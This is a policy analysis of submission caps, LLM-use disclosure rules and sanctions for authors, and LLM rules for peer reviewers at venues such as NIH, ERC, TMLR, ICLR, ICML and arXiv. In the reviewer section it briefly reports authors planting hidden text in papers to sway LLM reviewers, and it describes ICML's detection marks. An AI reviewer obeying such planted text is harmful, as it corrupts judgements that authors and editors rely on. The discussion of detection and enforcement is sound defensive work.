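| Cap per person | Prolific researchers and their co-authors | Removes little if few people exceed it |
| Bar on reapplying | Rejected applicants, including misjudged ones | Postpones some applications instead of preventing them |
| Institutional quota | Universities, and researchers with little influence there | Moves the reviewing elsewhere |
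| Submission fee | Authors without funds | Barely deters well-funded ones |
| Reciprocal reviewing | Authors, especially groups new to the field | Adds reviewers of uneven quality |

NIH allows each researcher six applications a year (Shah, 2026, *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*). How much such a cap reduces submissions depends on how many people exceed it. Imagine 1,000 investigators, of whom 980 send 1.5 applications on average and 20 send ten each. A cap of six would cut the total from 1,670 to 1,590, or about 5%. If those 20 people used an LLM to send 50 each, the total would be 2,470 without the cap and still 1,590 with it. Caps therefore protect against extreme use even where they barely reduce the current volume.

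A cap can also raise the average quality of submissions. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) analyses quotas that authors can't sell or give away. An author with only two places a year uses up one of them by submitting a weak paper, even if an LLM made the paper easy to write. The organiser therefore benefits from what authors privately know about their own work. ICML uses this knowledge without a quota by asking authors with several submissions to rank them and flagging papers whose review scores differ greatly from the author's ranking.

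The ERC already limits applicants to one proposal, with few exceptions, and temporarily bars many unsuccessful applicants. According to the University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*, people whose proposals scored B at the first step in 2026, or C in 2025 or 2026, could not enter the corresponding 2027 call. The panels will turn away at least 6,478 Starting Grant applicants at the first step in 2027. If the rules stay the same, many of them will have to miss the next call, so a fall in applications in 2028 wouldn't be evidence of weaker demand. The restrictions are hardest on good applicants whose proposals reviewers misjudged in a hurried first reading.

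Institutional quotas limit each university to a fixed number of applications. The funder reads fewer, but each university has to choose among its candidates, usually with less expertise in the subject than a national panel. A new arrival with an unusual project may do badly if senior colleagues run the selection. A funder that uses quotas should at least ask universities how they chose, and scale the quotas so that small institutions can still take part.

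Fees work poorly for large grants. The ERC's 2027 budget comes to about €77,000 per application, so a fee of €200 would deter hardly anyone whose university paid it. The same fee could stop an unfunded author from submitting to a journal. Bergstrom and Gross expect fees to select authors by their institutions' resources, and they suspect that a journal that raised its fee when others didn't would lose some of its best authors to competitors. Delay affects everyone who submits. The paper on quotas cites economists who found that slow decisions can deter weak submissions, and one model in which a moderate fee combined with a moderate delay worked best. Few organisers would choose to delay decisions, particularly in a fast-moving field.

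Reciprocal reviewing increases the number of reviewers along with the number of papers. If each paper needs four reviews and adds one reviewer who writes four, the conference has exactly enough reviews. It has too few when authors nominate the same person on several papers. Reciprocal reviewing also can't ensure that people who review under threat of having their own papers rejected will do careful work.

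Agarwal and colleagues explain that if a submission to ICML abuses the process, the chairs can desk-reject every paper by each of its authors, even those who didn't know about the abuse. This gives heads of large groups a strong reason to read the papers they put their names on. But it can cause a student's paper to be rejected because the student happened to share a co-author with the offender. The chairs also require authors who submit several related papers to cite and discuss each one in the others, so that reviewers can see when someone has split one result into many.

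Organisers can also reduce the other terms in the load sum. Take a journal that receives 1,000 manuscripts, desk-rejects half, gets two reviews for each of the others, and sends half of those back to the same reviewers after revision. It needs 1,500 reviews, or 1,000 if the editors judge the revisions themselves. Bergstrom and Gross recommend that editors do so, and that journals pass the reviews of rejected papers on to the next journal. In their model, desk rejection helps authors, readers and reviewers, but journals that share a pool of reviewers use it too little, because each journal bears only part of the harm from tiring them out. They also favour experiments with paying reviewers. In recent trials modest payments sped up reviewing, though payment might put off people who now review from a sense of duty.

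Research POP describes a proposal to draw lots among the best applications. A panel would still have to read the applications to identify the best ones, but it would no longer have to rank those.

### TMLR's quota, worked through

Most caps count a paper in full against every author. *JPART*, a public administration journal, has done this since July 2026. It allows each author up to three submissions per calendar year, with no more than two ending in desk rejection. A paper with nine authors uses a third of each person's yearly allowance.

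TMLR counts shared papers for less. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* set two numbers: an author who only writes alone can submit two papers a year, and one who only writes nine-author papers can submit nine. A formula by Shah fills in the rest. Each author starts the year with a budget of 2, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

1 / (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/aᵖ)

The value of *p* has to make a nine-author paper cost exactly 2/9, which gives about 0.54.

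| Authors on the paper | Cost to each author | Papers a year if all are this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 |

Suppose a researcher submits one solo paper, one with three authors, one with five and one with nine. The total is 1.00 + 0.45 + 0.32 + 0.22 = 1.99, so all four fit within the budget, but no more will until January. Desk-rejected papers count toward the total, and so do revised versions of rejected papers, since TMLR treats them as new submissions. Reviewers and action editors, who handle the papers, get double the budget, which rewards reviewing without requiring it.

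The rule favors large teams, and authors could exploit it by adding co-authors who do no work. Shah measures credit with an established formula that gives the first of nine authors about 35% of the credit. Someone who writes two solo papers earns 2 units of credit. The same person could submit nine papers and earn about 3.2 units by adding eight idle co-authors to each. Shah's stricter version sets *p* to 1 so that padding the author list can't raise a lead author's total above 2. However, it would allow only five nine-author papers a year.

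TMLR has some protection against padded author lists. Its policies require every author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution and to take responsibility for the whole paper, and being added to a paper uses up part of a person's own submission budget. However, people who never planned to submit to TMLR lose nothing by lending their names.

### Effects on volume and on newcomers

Submissions have kept growing under several of these limits. ICML already had reciprocal reviewing when its submissions nearly doubled, and the ERC already had its one-proposal rule and its bars on reapplying when applications rose by 60%. Both increases might have been even larger without the limits. A fair test would compare similar venues with and without a cap over the same years, and would track the papers that the cap kept out. If their authors send them to another journal in the same field, the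 same reviewers may still have to read them.

A per-author cap also does little if the growth in submissions comes from new authors. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) lists conference caps of 7 to 25 papers per author, which would hardly affect a first-time author with two. According to ICLR, machine-learning venues have observed that much of the recent rise comes from papers with no author qualified to review. Each of these papers needs several reviews, but its authors can't provide any in return. For 2027, ICLR therefore allows each author at most one such paper.

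The rule targets the source of the growth in submissions, so it falls mainly on newcomers. A new group with two good papers must hold one back or find a qualified co-author, and finding one is harder outside well-connected institutions. One paper is still enough to enter the field, so the rule seems defensible where reviewers are scarce. It would be fairer if the conference also offered newcomers a way to qualify, such as a supervised first review.

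Ordinary caps can also hurt junior researchers through their co-authors. Suppose a professor submits eight papers, each with a different student, to a conference with a cap of seven. The professor loses an eighth of their submissions, while one student may lose their only paper. Cao, Li and colleagues show in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* that a conference with more than three authors in total can't always enforce a cap without harming co-authors who kept to it. The method in *Accept More, Reject Less* reduces this harm by choosing more carefully which papers to drop, and it cut unnecessary desk rejections by up to 19% on 11 years of ICLR data. TMLR's rule can block students in the same way, because every author needs enough budget left.

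Before adopting a limit, an organiser can apply it to last year's submissions and calculate what share it would have blocked. A limit that would have blocked only 2% won't solve a shortage of reviewers. The organiser should then check how many of the blocked papers had an author with no other submission, and how many the reviewers had accepted.

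## Setting rules for authors and applicants

Once an organiser has decided how many submissions each author may send, it has to decide what authors may do with an LLM when they write them. There are five basic rules, and an organiser can combine some of them:

| Rule | Main argument for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Costs nothing to run | Authors have to guess what editors will tolerate |
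| Responsibility only: authors answer for everything in the text, however they produced it | Covers LLMs, paid writers and careless co-authors alike, and a visible error can prove a breach | Readers don't learn how the authors worked |
| Disclosure | Readers know which parts to check | Hidden use is hard to prove |
| Limits on kinds of use | Protects what the organiser is paying for, such as original ideas | The boundaries are hard to define |
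| Ban | Short and clear | Removes language help from second-language writers, and catches mainly careless authors |

Most journals require authors to disclose their use of AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the AI rules of 5,114 highly ranked journals in January 2025. They found that 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, two allowed it without requiring disclosure, and 1,529 had no AI policy. By October, almost 800 more journals required disclosure.

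### What funders require

Funders disagree much more than journals do. NIH has one of the strictest rules. Starting with the 25 September 2025 deadline, NIH (2025) refuses to treat an application as the applicant's original ideas if all or any section of it is "substantially developed by AI". The notice, NOT-OD-25-132, doesn't define "substantially", but it accepts AI help "for limited aspects or in specific circumstances". NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) describes the purpose of this help as reducing administrative burden. The notice also commits NIH to using the latest technology to detect AI text, and it introduced the cap of six applications a year.

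The ERC holds applicants responsible for their proposals but doesn't require a separate statement about AI. In a position last updated on 25 March 2026, ERC (2023) recognises that researchers regularly use AI or other people to generate ideas, search the literature, and revise, translate or summarise text. Applicants keep "full and sole authorship responsibilities", including for acknowledgements and plagiarism.

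Other funders ask for some form of disclosure. According to *Funding Agency AI Policies*, a comparison by the software company thesify, NSF encourages applicants to indicate whether and how they used generative AI, and UKRI expects them to be transparent about it. The Wellcome Trust, a large British health charity, requires applicants to declare AI use unless the AI only helped with language. Applicants should check the funder's own page before relying on such a comparison.

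NSF suggests that applicants disclose LLM use, while Wellcome requires them to disclose uses such as drafting the methods. UKRI's applicants can't easily tell whether disclosure is required or only suggested. A funder that intends to penalize applicants for not disclosing LLM use should say that they "must" disclose it.

### What journals, conferences and arXiv require

Publishers broadly agree that an AI can't be an author and that authors should disclose its use, but they disagree about what it may write. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* covers 84 journals with AI rules, of which 38 prohibited AI-generated content and 22 allowed it. In *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, 77 of 100 journals allowed such content and 16 didn't. A doctor who submits a rejected paper to another medical journal could therefore find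 that it prohibits AI-generated text the first journal allowed.

The disclosure rules also differ in what they cover. Elsevier asks authors for a separate declaration in the manuscript. In its abstract guidelines, the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2025) asks for a sentence at the end of the abstract whenever AI produced new text, and a description in the methods when researchers used AI in the study itself. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now require a statement in every published paper. Their editors write in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams et al., 2026) that using AI should carry no "penalty", but that authors must name the tools and the tasks.

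In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had AI disclosure policies. Most of these policies borrow from one of four professional societies, and none of the four specifies what details a disclosure statement should contain. The societies have made only minor changes to their policies since early 2023, although the tools have changed greatly.

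For the 2026 conference, ICLR's chairs announced that they would desk-reject papers that used LLMs extensively without disclosing it. They used detectors to choose papers for closer checking, and promised to act only if an area chair found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. This protects authors from detector errors. But an author who hides LLM use and checks the text carefully leaves no such evidence, so ICLR can enforce the disclosure rule mainly against careless authors.

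The preprint server arXiv holds each author responsible for the entire contents of a paper, however they were generated, according to its code of conduct, quoted by Research Information. It permits AI as a research tool, which *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) confirmed when announcing a new limit on submissions from all authors. It penalizes authors who leave an LLM's mistakes in the text.

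### How often authors disclose

He and Bu searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. They estimated that the rate of AI content in the same quarter was about 40 times as high, which implies roughly 17%.

Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported this as one disclosure for every 40 papers suspected of using AI. That is a loose reading, because it compares a share of text (17%) with a share of papers (0.43%). The gap is wider than 40 to 1 if many authors each used an LLM for only a few sentences. But it may be narrower because He and Bu looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements, and would have missed the statements that many journals ask for just before the references.

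He and Bu found that AI use grew about equally fast in journals with and without an AI policy. They didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and papers can take many months to appear, so this doesn't show that the policies failed. Most of the policies also permit AI use, so there is little reason to expect them to reduce it.

The American Association for Cancer Research used an AI-text detector to check 46,500 abstracts submitted to its ten journals from 2021 to 2024 (Evanko and Di Natale, *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*). The detector found AI text in 23% of the 2024 abstracts, compared with 0.22% of those submitted before ChatGPT's release. The study's summary doesn't report how many authors disclosed using AI, so it shows only how much use they might have had to disclose. The detector also couldn't distinguish drafting from translation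 and editing, which some journals exempt from disclosure.

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares detection and disclosure in 7,251 articles from *JAMA Network Open*, a large medical journal, between January 2022 and March 2025. The detector flagged 195 articles, and six of those (3.1%) contained a disclosure that an LLM had been used for the writing. Some of the flags must be wrong, because the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before LLMs became popular. But even if half the flags were wrong and all six disclosures were among the correct ones, the disclosure rate would be only about 6%. The detector did not flag nine other articles that contained a disclosure, possibly because their authors had used the LLM lightly.

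Disclosure has become more common since then. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* cites a disclosure rate of about 6% across 13 JAMA Network journals from August to October 2025. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosures in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025, mostly in Elsevier's journals.

Disclosure rates are far higher in computer science. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure statements in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, and in 64% of the 19,525 submissions they examined from ICLR 2026. EMNLP authors could disclose in a submission checklist, while ICLR encouraged a separate section and threatened to reject papers that failed to disclose AI use. Computer scientists may also feel less embarrassed about using AI. But the Elsevier figures also suggest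 that authors disclose much more often when they are asked to do it in a specific place.

More disclosure statements don't necessarily give readers more information. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authorship didn't explain the repetition. The statement, that the LLM had only polished the language, may have been true of all 95 papers, but the authors evidently hadn't written it to describe their own work. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026), which argues for mandatory detailed disclosure in mathematics, includes a more useful statement. It names the model and lists four tasks the model did, including a search for legal precedents and help with the bibliography, so readers know which parts of the essay to check.

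### Why authors stay silent

Nearly half of journal authors don't acknowledge the full extent of their AI use, according to an Oxford University Press survey reported in Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). Some probably don't know that they should. JAMA's guidelines require disclosure when AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" a manuscript, but not for "checking grammar, spelling, and similar". *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* describes an informal test in which a chatbot produced nearly identical text when asked to edit and when asked only to check grammar. Somebody who asks only for a grammar check can therefore get a full edit without noticing.

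One solution is to remove the exemption for "light editing". Glynn, a critic Bradford quotes in *The Scientist*, wants publishers to do this because light editing has no clear boundary. The change would be simple, but almost every paper would soon carry the same sentence about language, and readers would learn to skip it. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, prefers disclosure in proportion to risk, since a yes-or-no statement can't distinguish help with wording from help with interpreting data.

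Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose AI use for 21 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average score was 4.02 for generating synthetic data, 3.54 for proposing hypotheses, 3.31 for translating a paper, 2.96 for writing code and below 2.5 for editing for readability. Scores were about half a point higher when the AI did most of the work with little supervision. Actual disclosures followed almost the opposite order. At ICLR, 96.5% of disclosure statements mentioned editing and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data, although using AI for editing is also much more common. Respondents volunteered for the survey, so people with strong opinions are probably overrepresented.

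Authors also fear that honesty will count against them. Suppose an author has a 25% chance of acceptance and believes that disclosure would lower it to 23%. If editors discover undisclosed use with probability q and then reject the paper, silence gives the author this chance:

25% × (1 − q)

Disclosure is the better choice only if q, the chance of being caught, is above 8%. At a venue that acts only on careless mistakes, a careful author will think q is close to zero. Reducing the disadvantages of disclosing helps with such authors, but raising the penalty for not disclosing hardly does, since they don't expect to be caught.

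Second-language writers have another reason not to disclose LLM use. A statement that an LLM translated the paper suggests that its authors aren't native speakers, which double-blind review would otherwise partly hide. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose hiding statements about language help until review ends.

### Whether disclosure lowers a reader's opinion

Mohapatra and Pruthi summarise a 2026 experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, in which people rated research abstracts that disclosed different amounts of LLM involvement. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by an LLM highest for clarity, and fully LLM-written abstracts lowest for quality and trust. When an abstract had no disclosure, readers speculated about where the text came from. A disclosure statement settled those suspicions and made them trust the text more.

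Disclosure may therefore pose little risk to authors who used an LLM for editing, but more to those who had one draft the text. However, if the abstracts with different labels also had different wording, the writing itself could explain some of the gap. Rating an abstract is also very different from deciding whether to accept a paper. Evanko and Di Natale found that manuscripts with AI text had a substantially higher rejection rate before peer review, but they measured detected use, so this isn't evidence that editors punish disclosure.

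*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) suggests that readers who learn only that a paper used AI may judge it before they can see how its authors checked the output. "We used ChatGPT to analyse the interviews" invites suspicion. Readers can better assess the analysis if the paper says, "ChatGPT sorted the 200 interview answers into themes, and two of us independently re-sorted 50 of them and agreed with it on 46."

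A large conference could measure how disclosure affects review scores with almost no extra work. It could show reviewers the disclosure for a random half of its submissions, hide it for the other half until the scores are in, and compare the average scores. With 2,000 submissions and a standard deviation of one point, the estimated difference would be accurate to within about 0.09 points. Until somebody runs this test, it seems sensible to collect disclosure statements on the submission form, show them to editors, and give reviewers only what they need to assess the methods.

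### Three cases under one clause

NIH's phrase "substantially developed by AI" is hard to apply because one word in it is undefined. Suppose three applicants use an LLM in different ways. Ana asks it to correct the grammar in a finished application. Ben gives it his notes and a dozen papers, and it drafts his background section, which he checks. Carla asks it for possible research aims, picks the best and writes the whole application herself.

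If "developed" refers to wording, Ben has broken the rule, because an LLM wrote most of a section, and Carla hasn't. If it refers to ideas, Carla has broken it and Ben probably hasn't, because a background section mostly describes other people's work. NIH's stated concern is originality, which supports the second reading. But it plans to enforce the rule with detectors, which can recognise only wording, so they would probably flag Ben's application but not Carla's. Ana is fine on either reading, unless her grammar check turned into a rewrite that a detector flags.

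A usable rule would name the tasks and attach a duty to each:

- Applicants may use an LLM to correct, reword or translate text they wrote themselves, and need not declare it.
- If an LLM drafted a passage, the applicants must name the section on the form, along with the person who checked its claims and references.
- If an LLM suggested a question, hypothesis, aim or method that the applicants adopted, they must explain what it suggested and what they changed or tested.

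The three applicants would fare differently under different rules:

| | Ana: grammar | Ben: drafted background | Carla: LLM's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Probably allowed | Depends on "developed" | Depends on "developed" |
| ERC | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Wellcome, according to thesify | Allowed | Must declare | Must declare |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi's proposal for papers | Disclosure optional | Disclosure recommended | Disclosure mandatory |
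| The task-based rule above | Allowed | Must name the section and checker | Must explain the LLM's part |

The task-based rule treats correction and rewording alike, so it avoids JAMA's problem with grammar checks. It also requires the most from Carla, whose use of the LLM matters most to a funder that pays for ideas. Such a funder might prefer to exclude her and could write "the applicants must have thought of the aims themselves". But it couldn't tell from the text whether she had complied, and a ban would give her a strong reason to hide what she did.

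Carla can also hide it when a rule requires disclosure. The template that Mohapatra and Pruthi propose makes this a little harder, because authors have to state for each important task whether they used AI, didn't use it, or had no such task. Carla would have to write something false instead of leaving a line out. Some people who would omit an awkward fact won't lie in writing, and a false statement is easier to punish if evidence emerges later.

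### Sanctions and the process each one needs

A missing disclosure and a fabricated dataset should not lead to the same penalty. The more a sanction takes away, the better the evidence and the process need to be:

| Sanction | What the author loses | Sufficient evidence | Minimum process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a statement | Almost nothing | The author's answer to a question | An email |
| Desk rejection | One submission and some months | An error that a person has confirmed, such as an invented reference | Written reasons and a few days to reply |
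| Suspension from a venue | A year or more of submissions | The same, plus evidence of who was responsible | Notice, a reply, a second decision-maker and an appeal |
| Loss of a grant, or a misconduct finding | Income, staff and reputation | Proof of fabrication, plagiarism or a deliberately false statement | A formal investigation, access to the evidence and an independent appeal |

arXiv's suspension lasts one year. 404 Media quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, as requiring "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check the LLM's output. Dietterich's examples include invented references and a chatbot's leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the year, authors must first get new papers accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a slightly milder version to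 CERN Courier (2026), in which the second stage applies in a number of cases and typically ends after three such papers.

arXiv sets a high standard of evidence. According to TechSpot, moderators must verify the evidence before arXiv imposes a penalty, and authors can appeal. Deciding whom to suspend is harder. arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be on the paper. For teams of thousands, Sigurðsson said that arXiv would trust the collaboration to identify the member who posted the paper without clearance and to impose the main sanction. A statistician on a five-author paper gets no such exception and could be suspended for a year because a colleague pasted in an unchecked bibliography. As with ICML's rule on abusive submissions, a shorter suspension for co-authors who had no part in the error would be fairer and still give them a reason to read the final version.

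*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that experts in research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. It relies on software and readers' complaints to find suspect papers, so it will miss many offenders. That is unfair to the few it catches, but less troubling than punishing innocent people.

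NIH can impose much heavier penalties with fewer published safeguards. If it detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in US health research. At the same time, it may disallow costs, withhold future awards, and suspend or possibly terminate the grant. NIH could therefore stop paying a laboratory's staff before anyone has decided whether misconduct took place. The notice sets no threshold for a detector's score and doesn't describe how a grant-holder could respond to one. NIH would do better to wait for the outcome of the investigation before imposing these penalties, unless there is a separate reason to think public money is at risk.

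Applicants can't always clear themselves with old drafts. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, describes a novelist whose agent dropped her after a publisher ran her manuscript through Pangram, even though she had offered 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans. Friedman argues that such records prove little because a writer can use AI at every stage of revision. This also applies to the version histories that the NeurIPS chairs requested for position papers. If drafts prove so little, missing drafts shouldn't be treated as proof of guilt, particularly when authors had no warning that they should keep them.

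A disclosure made at submission is better protection. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that it records what the author said before anyone made an accusation. If Ben has already declared that an LLM drafted his background section, a high detector score for those pages gives the funder no new information, and it can spend its time checking his references. An organiser can further encourage disclosure by promising in the call never to reject a submission because of an honest declaration of permitted use.

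## Setting rules for reviewers

Reviewers have access to the same LLMs as authors, and most reviewers work unpaid and in a hurry. Organisers have to decide how reviewers may use LLMs and what happens if they break the rules.

### How many reviewers use LLMs

ICLR publishes its reviews, so anyone can run a detector on them. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that Pangram's detector classed 15,899 reviews for the 2026 conference (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram sells AI detection and used the post to urge conferences to adopt it. But the same detector classed none of the reviews it was run on from 2022 as fully AI-generated.

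It is doubtful that all of the 21% were fully AI-generated. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had LLMs polish reviews from 2017 or earlier, expand their main points or write new ones. Pangram flagged none of the originals but classed 3.1% of the polished versions as AI. That error can't explain much of the 21%, since correcting for it would only lower the figure to about 19% even if all the other ICLR reviews had been polished with an LLM. The number of reviewers who gave an LLM their own notes to write up matters more, because Saha and colleagues warn that detectors class many such reviews as fully AI-generated.

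*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) used the vocabulary method instead of a detector. It estimated that 27% of reviews for ICLR 2025 had an α above 15%, almost double the share a year earlier. Only 3.3% of the papers had an α that high.

Surveys of reviewers suggest wider use. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed ICML 2026 reviewers, and 662 of 1,311 (50.5%) said they had used an LLM. The most common uses were polishing their own text (74% of users), understanding the paper (67%) and looking at related work (38%). Only a small fraction of ICML's reviewers answered, and the survey excluded reviewers already caught breaking the conference's rules. In other fields, the publisher Frontiers found that most peer reviewers now use AI, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

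Senior researchers use LLMs about as often. In the ICML survey, 47% of area chairs had used one for their duties, and Sharma and colleagues found an α above 15% in 49% of area chairs' summaries for ICLR 2025.

### What is at stake

Confidentiality matters most for grant proposals, which describe ideas that nobody has carried out yet. A reviewer who pastes a proposal into a public chatbot gives it to the company that runs the chatbot. The risk is smaller for a paper already public as a preprint. Reviewers can avoid the risk by running a model on their own computer.

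A second concern is that a review may express an LLM's judgement instead of the reviewer's. Authors and editors expect an expert's opinion, and an organiser that wanted an LLM's opinion could request one itself and label it as such. Emi cites the economist Alex Imas, who argues that AI reviews will crowd out human ones because they take less effort, and that checking whether an AI review is good takes as much work as reviewing the paper.

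Some errors in LLM-assisted reviews also go unchecked. Of the ICML reviewers who used an LLM, 84% said they had verified its output very or extremely carefully, but 17% would not stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews. Authors then have to use their short reply to correct the mistakes. Some authors have also planted text in their papers to sway LLM reviewers. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids this, and funders should now guard against it, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission updates guidance on generative AI use in research*.

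### What funders, journals and conferences allow

NIH and the Australian Research Council prohibit reviewers from using generative AI in grant reviews, according to The Embassy of Good Science's *Responsible use of AI in peer review*. These bans deny language help to people who write in a second language, as a ban for authors does.

The ERC used to leave AI use to individuals. Science|Business' *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation* reported that the ERC's president said a ban would be "unpoliceable". In March 2026 the ERC adopted limits. Its *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) bars reviewers from delegating any part of the evaluation to an AI and from sending any part of a proposal to an external AI system.

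The first principle applies even to a model on the reviewer's own computer. A reviewer may not use it to summarize the proposal instead of reading it, to write a first draft of the review, or to check whether the review has missed anything important. Reviewers may search for information on the topic, and they may polish or translate their own text if it reveals nothing from the proposal. They may also use a secure tool to turn bullet points into paragraphs, but the ERC would rather receive the bullet points. That preference is sensible because a panel needs the reviewer's reasons and can read them in either form.

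The Swiss National Science Foundation is more permissive. Its *New guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence in peer reviews* let reviewers use AI to help evaluate proposals, provided that it doesn't replace their own judgement and that they protect confidential data.

Journals and conferences vary just as much. Kim and colleagues found that several computer vision conferences ban reviewers from using LLMs, while *Nature*, *PNAS* and the conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) allow them only for help with language. ACM forbids reviewers to share any of the paper with an LLM, but *Nature* allows it if the tool is secure. The main language-processing venue also lets reviewers use tools that help check proofs. The computer security conference CSF simply adopts the ERC's rules in its *Policy on the usage of AI by reviewers*.

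The Embassy of Good Science recommends that journals require reviewers to disclose any AI help. ICLR and COLM, a conference on language models, already require this, even when reviewers use AI only for cosmetic changes.

### ICML's two policies

ICML banned LLMs for reviewers in 2025. Before the 2026 conference, its chairs surveyed past reviewers, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, describe. About 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use LLMs. About 40% also said that losing LLM help with writing would hamper them, to the point that they might stop reviewing. The samples were small (74 answers in one survey and 150 in the other), but they clearly showed a divided field. The chairs therefore offered two policies, whose full text ICML published in advance:

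| Task | ERC | ICML Policy A | ICML Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish your own review | Allowed, without proposal content | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Look up background or related work | Allowed, without pasting in the proposal | Ordinary web search only | Allowed |
| Give the submission to an LLM | Only in a secure system, and not to evaluate it | Not allowed | Allowed if the tool doesn't train on it and limits storage |
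| Expand bullet points into a review | Only in a secure tool, adding no judgements | Not allowed | Not mentioned |
| Summarise the submission | Not as a substitute for reading it | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Find strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The matching worked as follows:

1. The authors of each paper either required Policy A or allowed Policy B. Of 23,918 papers in the main track, 7,041 (29%) required A.
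2. Reviewers stated a preference. Of those asked, 16% preferred A, 34% preferred B and 50% accepted either.
3. Any reviewer who was an author of a paper requiring A had to be willing to review under A. Authors who wanted human reviews therefore had to offer the same in return.
4. Papers requiring A went only to reviewers under A. Papers allowing B could go to reviewers under either policy.

Each reviewer followed one policy for all their papers, and 63% were under Policy A. The chairs didn't assign it to anyone who had asked for Policy B.

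Many reviewers broke the rules anyway. In the survey, 22.5% of those under Policy A admitted using an LLM. Under Policy B, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, such as brainstorming feedback or questions (24%), drafting part of the review (16%) or identifying strengths and weaknesses (15%). The policy didn't cover another common use, checking technical correctness (41%). Reviewers who thought they might have broken the rules often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

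### How ICML enforced the ban

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 506 reviewers used an LLM after agreeing not to, in 795 reviews, or about 1% of the total. Marks in the papers under review revealed the use, and a person checked every case. The chairs deleted the 795 reviews. They also removed from the pool the 51 reviewers caught using an LLM in more than half of their reviews, and deleted all of those reviewers' other reviews.

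Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, whom a submission's authors had nominated to review in return. The chairs desk-rejected the 497 papers tied to these reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so the chairs rejected no papers because of them.

The chairs calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the method would wrongly flag even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A. If people had written all of those reviews, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 53 of them, so a flag from this method is far stronger evidence than a detector score.

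However, the method misses a lot. It mostly catches reviewers who give the whole paper to an LLM and paste its answer into the form, and it never catches those who only ask an LLM to polish their own draft. Reviewers can also escape it by rewriting the answer or noticing the marks, and some LLMs don't react to the marks. The method was publicly known for almost the entire review period.

The survey gives a rough idea of how many rule-breakers ICML missed. About 11,300 reviewers were under Policy A. If 22.5% of those ICML didn't catch had used an LLM, it missed about 2,400 and caught roughly one in six. The true share caught is probably lower, because some people won't admit a breach even in an anonymous survey. When Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on a sample of reviews, it classed only 52% of those for papers under Policy A as human-written, compared with 37% for papers under Policy B. Some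 of the other 48% may have been only lightly edited with an LLM, but Policy A forbade that too.

### Whether co-authors should lose their papers

Rejecting a paper affects all its authors, though usually only one of them had broken the rule. At the conference's overall acceptance rate of 26.6%, about 130 of the 497 rejected papers would otherwise have been accepted. A doctoral student could lose the main result of a year's work because a co-author pasted in a review.

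ICML had a reasonable case for the penalty. It had warned authors that a reviewer's breach could lead to the rejection of all their submissions, but it rejected only those for which the offender was the designated reviewer. That person was reviewing on behalf of all the paper's authors, who received several reviews in return. The reviewers had also said that they preferred Policy A or would accept it. Because reviewers are unpaid, a conference has few other penalties that they would notice.

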